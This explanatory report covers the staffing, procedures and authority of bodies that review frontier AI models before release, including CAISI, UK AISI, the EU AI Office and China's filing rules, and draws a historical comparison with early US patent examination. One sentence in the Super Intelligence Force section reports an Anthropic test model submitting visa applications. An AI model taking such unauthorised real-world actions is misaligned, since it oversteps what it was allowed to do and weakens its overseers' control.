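# Staffing and structure of review bodies for frontier AI model releases

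## What does a release review body do?

A release review body is any group that examines a frontier AI model before its developer releases it, and decides or advises whether to release it, when, and to whom. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some review bodies belong to governments. The best known of these are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Others sit inside AI companies, and a few are private organisations that the companies invite in.

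The reviewers may be career scientists, outside specialists who come in for a few days, or senior officials who also run a department. The choice of reviewers affects how much they can examine, how quickly they can work, and whether anyone listens to them.

### One model's path through review

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes software far better than its last one did, and wants to sell access to it in six weeks. The review starts with notice: the company tells the reviewers what is coming and when. Notice could come much earlier than this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)

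The first phase of review should begin before training. Companies would notify the government of a planned training run, and over time this duty might grow to include writing a risk assessment and then getting official approval for the run.

Next, the testers need access to the model. A finished product refuses many harmful requests, so testing it is a poor way to learn what the underlying model can do. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

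The review body then tests the model, usually starting with the quickest tests. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers. In the first, software runs and grades large batteries of questions and tasks. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results look worrying, specialists move to the second tier and spend another week or two adapting their methods to the model and studying individual successes and failures. The third tier takes several weeks. It includes full red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous help or break the safeguards, and sometimes trials of how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The institute called this scheme an ideal that it was still working towards, and it left open whether the quick tests reliably pick out the models that need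 the longer ones. If the first tier misses a dangerous ability, the model won't go on to the second.

The testers now write a finding, for example that the imaginary model completed seven of ten simulated break-ins that its predecessor had failed. Someone reads the finding and either makes the decision or advises whoever will. The company could approve or refuse the release, but it might also offer the model to a few customers first, add monitoring, or switch off a feature.

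Checks continue after release because a model can still become more dangerous. The company may connect it to web search or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and outsiders may find new ways around its safeguards.

The real release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed much the same path. OpenAI showed the US government its release plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, the company started with a limited preview for a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. By July 8, the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the think tank Center for American Progress. The article is hostile to the arrangement, but it quotes OpenAI's own announcement for the main facts.

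### Testing, judging and deciding

A release review involves three jobs. Testers measure what the model can do, judges work out what the measurements mean outside the laboratory, and deciders choose what happens to the model.

A tester can count the seven break-ins, but whether that number is alarming depends on how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones, and on whether the people likely to misuse the model could already do as much without it. The AI Safety Institute wanted to settle as much of this as possible in advance, by mapping how a capability could lead to harm and setting thresholds for which results should trigger action. Even with a clear judgement that the model is dangerous, whoever decides on the release also has to weigh how much the model would help defenders and the downsides of a delay.

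Amazon's written safety framework separates testing a model from deciding whether to release it. Under the framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the testing team reports any result above a danger threshold to the executive in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and make the release decision. A template safety framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, likewise has separate headings for analysing a risk, deciding whether it is acceptable, and monitoring the model after release.

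AISI does the first job, much of the second and none of the third. In a paper on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a secondary check and "not a regulator", with no responsibility for what companies chose to release. Looking back on its first year, it added that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Its findings are advice that, according to a UK government factsheet, helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions".

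Separating testing from decision-making can go wrong if nobody brings the test results to the people making the decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, cabinet members, White House staff and others with influence over the president fought over the decision among themselves, and the test results had little effect on it.

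The work could be divided further, with one body assessing models and another making the final decision. Under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outsider to catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres do the assessments and leave the final decision with the agencies. Liu concedes that the extra step takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure facilities.

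The three jobs take different amounts of time, which is the main consideration for staffing. Testing requires engineers who know the tools and can spend weeks on one model. A virologist or a network defender might judge a well-written finding in a day or two. The decider may need only a few hours, but must have the authority to make the decision binding. A body could therefore employ permanent testers, bring in experts to judge the findings, and leave the decision to someone with little time to spare, as long as that person doesn't also have to do the testing.

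### Registration, examination and pre-approval

A review body's staffing needs depend on how thorough its reviews are. The lightest kind of review is registration, in which an official records a product once the paperwork is complete, without assessing the product's quality. This work is mostly clerical and requires almost no skilled labour per case.

Examination means judging the product's merits. Patent examiners, for example, read an application, search for earlier inventions and argue with the applicant's lawyer, all in about 19 hours per application on average (Frakes and Wasserman 2017, *Comments on Examination Time Goals*). But an inventor who fails to get a patent may still sell the invention.

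Under pre-approval, nobody may sell or use the product until the reviewer approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and cites the rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models for AI. Pre-approval always involves some examination, and usually much more than a review without the power to block release, because the reviewer is answerable for what reaches the public.

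The hours a review takes vary widely. The US, for example, has a lighter and a stricter review for medical devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that most new devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while the stricter review requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. In a brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Justice Department put the stricter review at an average of 1,200 hours per application, or about eight months of one person's work.

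Reactor designs take far more work to review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent an average of 179,395 staff hours on each of six designs, roughly a year's work for a hundred people. The totals ranged from 108,000 to 257,104 hours. The NRC's average for amending an existing licence was 263 hours. The workload here depends more on how much of the product is new than on what the product is. The same may hold for AI, where a minor update to a familiar model should need far less work than a model with abilities no one has seen before.

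### Four kinds of staff

Full-time staff have no other job, so they can learn the tools, remember previous cases and start on a new one the day it arrives. However, they must be paid even in months when there are no cases to review.

Part-time expert members are specialists who are appointed for a limited number of days and earn their living elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration may consult a committee of such outsiders on a medical device. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a standing committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In the NRC's schedule for the NuScale small reactor, the committee had a separate review phase after staff had drafted their safety evaluation, so it could criticise that draft instead of having to write its own.

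An ex officio member sits on a body because they hold another office, and they keep that office's duties. The NSA director's role under the executive order is ex officio, since it goes to whoever runs the agency. Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer notes, but this is not an ex officio arrangement because neither post automatically brings the other. Ex officio members bring authority and contacts but usually have very little time.

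Detailees are employees whom one agency or employer lends to another for a fixed period. They can fill a gap faster than recruitment can, and they take what they have learned with them when they return to their own employer. CAISI has a looser version of this arrangement, in which evaluators from across government may join its tests while still belonging to their own agencies.

### The review clock and the two errors

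A review clock is a time limit for a review and a rule for what happens when it runs out. The rule matters at least as much as the number of days. Under default approval, the product may proceed if the reviewer has not acted by the deadline. Under a default hold, it may not proceed until the reviewer acts, even if the deadline has passed.

The stated length of a review can also understate the total wait. When the FDA asks a device maker for more information, the time spent waiting does not count towards the agency's deadline goals. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that between 2003 and 2010 the FDA's own review time fell slightly while the time before a final decision rose substantially. With frontier models, the extra wait may come after the government's review period. The executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before selected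 partners receive it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the full delay can be longer.

A reviewer can err by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. More evidence makes both errors less likely. Without it, becoming stricter or more lenient reduces one only by increasing the other.

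The harm from a staff shortage depends on whether models are approved or held by default when their reviews are unfinished. Suppose a body receives three models a month and can review only two. Under default approval, one model in three is released before its review is finished, and eventually one of those will be dangerous. Under a default hold, the queue grows by one model a month. After six months, six models are waiting, and a new one is delayed by three months even if it is harmless.

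Reviewers can hide the shortage by doing every case quickly and badly, but then the burden of proof affects the outcome in place of the deadline. Patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner without the time to find a reason for refusal may grant a patent that should have been refused, as Frakes and Wasserman explain. Where the applicant has to prove safety, the same haste would tend to produce refusals and requests for more data.

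The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the American review period may be too short to identify the risks. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Releasing a model to a few partners, as with GPT-5.6, is one way to limit the harm from a review that is too short or too zealous.

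### What makes AI models unusual to review

Few companies make frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts five major American developers, all of which had agreed by May 2026 to give CAISI early access. Reviewers can therefore get to know every applicant well. The applicants are rich and have direct access to ministers.

Review bodies receive models often and in bunches. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The following month, the US government restricted Anthropic's models on June 12 and OpenAI's on June 26. A team sized for an average month would have struggled with two major cases in two weeks.

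Hiring more reviewers is hard because most of the people who could do the work are employed by the companies under review. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where salaries are higher than universities can match. Recruiting from the companies can also cause problems. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to lead CAISI in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. Two months later, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS.

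Finally, a delay in reviewing a safe model harms both its developer and those who go without the model's help in the meantime. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding security flaws that need fixing. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help from such models where appropriate.

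## Who reviews frontier models for governments today?

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to review a frontier model before release. The American system consists of an executive order, voluntary agreements between CAISI and five companies, and older powers such as export controls, which the government can apply to a model. Britain's reviewers have far more money than CAISI but no power to stop a release. The European Union can force a model off the market but doesn't require approval before release, and China requires companies to file with the authorities before launching a service to the public.

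### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gives three departments 60 days to build a review process: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult several other offices on the design, including the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST.

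The process begins with classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. Before declaring a model "covered" based on those tests, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST's director has a say in how the process works, but the NSA need not consult NIST about any particular model. Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing frontier models for the government before the order was issued.

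Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. It can also submit a covered model for a review of up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next so they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) bars using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order has no rule for what happens after that. In effect this is a weak form of default approval, because a company that never submits its model hasn't broken any rule either. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. The criteria are already narrow in one respect: they concern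 only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order also relies on existing funding and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as the benchmarking, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its only hiring provision directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. Some of them might test models, but the order doesn't reserve any for that work.

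Every official with a named part in designating a model serves ex officio, on top of a full-time job. The NSA director runs an intelligence agency, the head of CISA defends civilian networks, and the other two work for the president, one on cybersecurity and one on science. This can work if they only settle questions that a capable staff has prepared for them. For frontier models, the obvious candidate for that staff is CAISI.

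### CAISI's people, money and caseload

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It still has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware, though some members of Congress want to write it into law. It gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements. Its remit is wider than the order's because it tests for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as cyber risks.

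The centre has had three heads in 2026. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall ran it for three months and then resigned. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Raman took over in July. His appointment was not full-time, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute, NIST, was also serving as acting director.

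Press accounts describe the size of CAISI's staff but give no headcount. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, while Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff. But Transformer also reports a widespread view that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

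The institute's annual budget is reported as either $10 million or about $15 million. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and the Associated Press counts only that money. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, also awarded the Commerce Department $10 million to help the institute grow, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer describes this award as a loan split across two years, so it adds $5 million for 2026 and gets $15 million.

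The lower figure better reflects what CAISI can rely on. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute*, Representative Haley Stevens called the extra money a one-time grant and said that Congress had turned down a request for another $10 million in regular funding. If a tester costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 testers for a year, with nothing left for computing.

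CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, an average of a little more than one a month since its founding. This total is a poor measure of how many release reviews the centre could handle, because only some of the models were unreleased and the same small staff has other duties. They also test foreign models and, since March 2026, have been helping the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, to evaluate models for agencies to use. GSA says this help includes hands-on testing inside real federal workflows.

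Outsiders now have little information for judging CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI, which examines its models, more money and support.

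### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the government used a different power, export controls, to hold back Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had announced in April that it would give a new model, Mythos, to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread more widely, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

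The government told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The controls took the models off the market altogether, perhaps because a company selling access online can't readily check every user's nationality.

The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, which draws partly on reporting by Politico, the people who fought over it included former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence.

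Politico also listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Under Secretary for Industry and Security Jeffrey Kessler, and three White House staff members. None of them tests models as part of their job. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, so technical evidence was available, even if it hardly affected the outcome.

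Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry. The episode ended after the government and Anthropic worked together to strengthen the models' security. By August 4, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) was describing the episode as over, so the restriction lasted less than eight weeks and possibly much less.

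It is hard to say whether the decision was wrong or was right but badly made. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May. A reviewer can publish findings to show that a restriction is based on what the model does rather than who made it, but CAISI stopped publishing in the same month, so outsiders had no such findings to check.

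### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

Two weeks later, on June 25, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that the public would have to wait for the model. OpenAI began the limited preview the next day and confirmed that it had shared its partners' details with the authorities. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, agreed with the case for extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

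The model went on general sale on July 9, so the hold lasted 13 days from limited preview to public release.

The arrangement looks like the one in section 3 of the order, where the government and the developer choose trusted partners together, but the framework for doing this wasn't due until August 1. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", and cautioned that this degree of government access shouldn't become permanent. OpenAI didn't name its partners, so outsiders can't tell whether officials turned anyone down.

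CAISI's part was again peripheral, according to Transformer. One reason might be that approving customers is a different job from testing a model. An engineer can find out whether GPT-5.6 will write a working exploit, but CAISI's testers have no special skill in judging whether a particular bank or security firm can be trusted with it, which depends on the firm, its staff and its security. If reviews regularly end in limited releases, the review body will also need people who can vet customers, and the number of customers will affect its workload as much as the number of models does.

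### The framework since August

A White House official told CBS News that the framework was final shortly before an August 4 meeting with companies, though Forlini's sources called it a current draft. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who came to go over it. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News reported on September 10 that it still hadn't. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

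Companies have still used the process. Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By October the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

This is a little surprising, because the order gives the central decision to the NSA. Perhaps the NSA decides which models are covered and Commerce then runs the review. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, notes that CAISI has a role in the framework, and Transformer had earlier reported that this role would be "crucial". But while the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell who has to approve what.

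The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running CAISI. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. On October 12, news broke of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

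These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they come from both sides of the arrangement and they agree. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, and June gives some support to the second view, because CAISI's distance from the people making the decision seems to have left it with good evidence but no influence. The change doesn't add testers, and if anything, moving three senior people out of a tiny team leaves it with less supervision.

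### Does the Super Intelligence Force review models?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Its name uses his preferred term for AI, and its job is to coordinate federal AI policy. Despite its seniority, there is no sign that it has a say over which models are released.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its charter directs it to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and to treat industry as the main manager of those risks, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting). The Force adopted the charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due by mid-February 2027. The administration can extend the Force's work or hand it to an agency.

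At that first meeting the Force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A separate working group handles the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI executives signed in September. The president's science advisers will write a risk study for the Force, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

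None of this work evaluates models before deployment. The Force comes closest to handling individual models after something has gone wrong. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force is also building a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. Curi's article describes the model reviews separately, as a process that already existed inside Commerce.

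The Force could still affect future reviews. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its report to the president will cover standards for advanced models. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that one outcome may be dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The Force's most recent known work, on December 3, concerned the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed on dates for setting up internal teams, hiring outside auditors and adopting minimum controls.

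The leaders of the Force are as busy as the officials in the executive order. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. The three vice chairs are Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and Wiles. Its members include the vice president and the defense secretary. Their workload is tolerable for a four-month policy study, since they mostly need to commission work and debate it. It would be a bigger problem for reviewing models, because new ones keep arriving and each needs attention within weeks.

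Cairncross is the clearest case of one person with too many jobs. Besides his work as National Cyber Director, he advises the NSA on which models are covered, has helped manage CAISI, co-leads the Accord working group with Clayton, and took part in the discussions over Mythos.

### Britain's AISI

AISI's legal position is similar to CAISI's. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on companies for access to their models. No statute sets a review period, so the developer decides how long AISI has with a model. AISI has also had an interim director since September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

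The big difference between AISI and CAISI is funding. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's at about an eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer starts from a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press from one of $10 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

With this budget, AISI has built a staff more than three times the size of CAISI's. The gap between their budgets is proportionally even larger, so AISI can also spend more per person on salaries, computing or outside contractors.

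Comparing caseloads is less useful. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025, while CAISI, the smaller body, had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026. This doesn't show that CAISI is more productive, because an evaluation can be a few days of automated questions or several weeks of attacks by experts, and the totals count both equally.

The testers' findings are a better comparison. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that AISI's extra people and money make a difference, but it isn't conclusive. The companies write these documents, and CAISI may have found weaknesses that it reported privately or that the government preferred to keep secret.

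AISI also seems to have more influence inside its own government, even though it has no power over releases. It shares its findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence. CAISI's weakness in June may therefore have had less to do with its lack of legal authority than with its poor connections to the people who made the decisions. But AISI's work has been easier in one respect, because the companies whose models it tests are mostly American, and British ministers can rarely decide whether those models go on sale.

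### The EU AI Office and China's filing system

The European Union has the legal authority that CAISI and AISI lack. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations carries such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

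The Commission supervises all this through its AI Office, whose first director, Lucilla Sioli, started in 2024. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officials, and AI safety is the work of only one of its several units. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model. These experts have jobs elsewhere, so the EU combines permanent officials with part-time specialists, which the American order doesn't do.

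The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so a developer that has met its duties can launch without waiting for an answer, and there is no review deadline. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice promise to give the office a safety report by about the time of launch. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict it or order it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A staff shortage at the AI Office would therefore leave dangerous models on sale for longer without delaying safe ones.

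China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose provincial offices handle applications first. The company can't properly open the service to the public until the authorities have accepted the filing, so the process is closer to pre-approval than to registration.

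The system handles many cases because companies assess their own services against a published standard and officials then check the results. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Most were far from the frontier, and much of the assessment concerns politically or socially forbidden content, which is much quicker to test for than the ability to break into a network.

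## What happened when cabinet officers examined patents alongside their other duties?

Like the officials named in Executive Order 14409, the first Americans to review patents did it on top of other full-time jobs. Three of the most senior people in the government examined inventions from 1790 to 1793. A clerk with no legal power to refuse inventions then registered them until Congress brought in salaried examiners in 1836. The cabinet officers' heavy workload, the usual explanation for their failure, explains less of the record than it seems to.

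### The board of 1790

In April 1790 Congress passed *An Act to promote the progress of useful Arts*, which put the Secretary of State (Thomas Jefferson), the Secretary of War (Henry Knox) and the Attorney General (Edmund Randolph) in charge of granting patents. Any two of them could grant an inventor the sole right to make, use and sell a new invention for up to fourteen years if they judged it "sufficiently useful and important". Inventors they turned down could not appeal.

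The Act set only one review deadline. After the board had agreed to a patent, the Attorney General had fifteen days to check that the document conformed to the law. The board had no deadline for its own decision, so applications could wait indefinitely.

The government had only three executive departments at the time, and Congress had assigned patent examination to the heads of two of them. The legal historian Kara Swanson (2020), in *Making Patents*, points out that Congress could expect such men to know about machines and science as well as law, and that a Secretary of War was likely to understand engineering. Jefferson was an inventor himself. The board therefore had some expertise at a time when the government didn't have a technical library.

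State Department records of the board's meetings between April 17 and July 9, 1790 show only Jefferson and Knox attending. Since a patent needed two votes, either man could block it whenever Randolph was absent.

Jefferson was pleased with the law at first. In June 1790 he wrote that it had "given a spring to invention beyond my conception", though he thought many of the inventions trifling, according to *Patents*, a page from the museum at his home, Monticello.

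The Act required a detailed description, and a model where possible, only when the board granted the patent. Early petitioners tended to praise an invention's benefits without explaining how it worked, so the board began asking for more. In its first week it asked the inventor Nathan Read for plans and descriptions, looked at them, and then asked for models as well. It also called inventors in to explain their work. By February 1791 Jefferson was calling the demand for fuller descriptions, drawings or models a "general rule".

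This gave the board better evidence, but at the inventors' expense. The official patent fees totaled $4 or $5. A stagecoach from New York to Philadelphia could cost $5 and take two days, and the inventor might then have to pay for lodgings and a model without knowing whether the board would grant a patent.

The board also made rules about what deserved a patent. It would not grant one for a new use of a known machine, a change of material, or a mere change of form. None of these rules was in the Act, though all later became part of patent law. They may have come too late to save the board much work. In *Thomas Jefferson and the Patent Act of 1793*, Walterscheid (1998) infers from their absence in a patent bill Jefferson drafted in 1791 that the board adopted them only in late 1792.

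### Four steamboat patents in one day

The board's best-known case concerned four inventors, John Fitch, James Rumsey, Nathan Read and John Stevens, with overlapping claims to uses of steam power. The board scheduled a hearing for the first Monday of February 1791. In late January a State Department clerk told Fitch that the board had called off the hearing because it preferred to wait for a new patent law. Congress adjourned without passing one. When the board took up the case again in April, Jefferson argued that the Act gave it no authority to decide who had invented something first. On August 26 the board granted patents to all four.

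The result was close to useless for the inventors. Fitch's investors soon gave up because he had not won a clear monopoly. The historian Frank Prager, whom Swanson quotes, called the following years a period of "suspended activity" and "confusion", in which neither the four patentees nor anyone else improved the technology.

The board had set aside a day for the hearing but cancelled it because it thought the law lacked a rule for choosing. If Jefferson was right about the board's powers, it would have issued the same four patents even if its members had been less busy.

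### What the work did to Jefferson's time

In December 1790, eight months after the Act, the House of Representatives appointed a committee to amend it. By the following February Jefferson had drafted his own bill to remove the board altogether. The Secretary of State would issue a certificate to anyone who paid the fee and filed the right papers. To enforce it, however, the inventor would have to file copies in every federal district court and advertise in a newspaper in every district. Fitch protested that he would have to go "all the way from Kentucky to Cape Cod". (The editors of Jefferson's papers date the draft to December 1791, but Walterscheid uses Fitch's protest, which reached the House on February 10, to show that it was probably ten months older.)

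Congress still hadn't acted by April 1, 1792, a year later, when Jefferson wrote to Hugh Williamson, the congressman in charge of the next attempt. In the letter, printed in *The Works of Thomas Jefferson* (1904), he begged for relief from a duty that "cuts up his time into the most useless fragments". He explained that the inventions took a long time to understand, and that without that time he had given "undue & uninformed opinions" on rights that were often valuable.

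The same volume shows that on the day of the letter he also settled who would be his new chief clerk and sent the governor of South Carolina a draft agreement with Spain on returning fugitives. Three days later he finished an opinion on how to divide seats in Congress, with calculations for all fifteen states. In March he had written several papers on negotiations with Spain.

The board received at least 114 patent applications in its first two years, or only about one a week. But each could involve a different kind of machine, and Jefferson had to learn about it in the gaps between other jobs. Someone with one free day a week might have kept up, but if those eight hours were split into sixteen half-hours, they would keep having to start again.

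Jefferson also had no technical staff. He had been Secretary of State for less than three weeks when Congress passed the Act, and the office he inherited mostly copied documents. In another letter of April 1, 1792, he told a man interested in the chief clerkship that it offered "one continued scene of drudgery in copying papers". Clerks could write out a patent once the board had approved it, but no one could study the machine and give him a finding to accept or reject.

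### Registration and William Thornton

In February 1793, Congress replaced the board with a new patent law. Inventors now received a patent after swearing that they believed they were the true inventor, filing a description and paying $30. The Attorney General still had fifteen days to check the form of the patent. Three arbitrators would decide between conflicting pending applications, a procedure whose absence had stopped the board in the steamboat case. Anyone who thought an inventor had obtained a patent by deceit had three years to ask a federal court to repeal it.

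Congress could have kept examination and assigned it to someone else. Rumsey had suggested a board of professors to Jefferson as early as 1789. Jefferson left the idea out of his bill, and Congress followed the English practice of granting patents freely and letting judges settle disputes. Twenty years later Jefferson decided that professors would have been better, because judges knew so little about mechanics.

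It is less clear that inventors wanted the change. Walterscheid thinks the delays and the low number of grants must have frustrated them. Swanson finds little evidence that many inventors pressed for a new law and attributes the change to the officials' complaints.

The new system was small at first. The State Department issued 22 patents in 1794 and 44 in 1801, each written out by hand. In 1802 Secretary of State James Madison gave the work to William Thornton, the first federal employee to process patents full-time. Thornton had trained as a physician in Edinburgh and won the competition to design the Capitol. He and Madison were close friends and owned racehorses together. He kept the job until he died in 1828.

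The law gave Thornton no power to refuse an application, but he tried to refuse those he thought were not new. Inventors complained, and the Attorney General ruled in several opinions that Thornton had to grant the patent if the paperwork was complete. He then began warning applicants by letter. If they persisted, he sometimes described them in the patent as "alleged" inventors or listed earlier inventions on the back. One patentee sued him for libel after he repeatedly claimed in public that a patent on a piece of mill machinery, the "winged gudgeon", was invalid.

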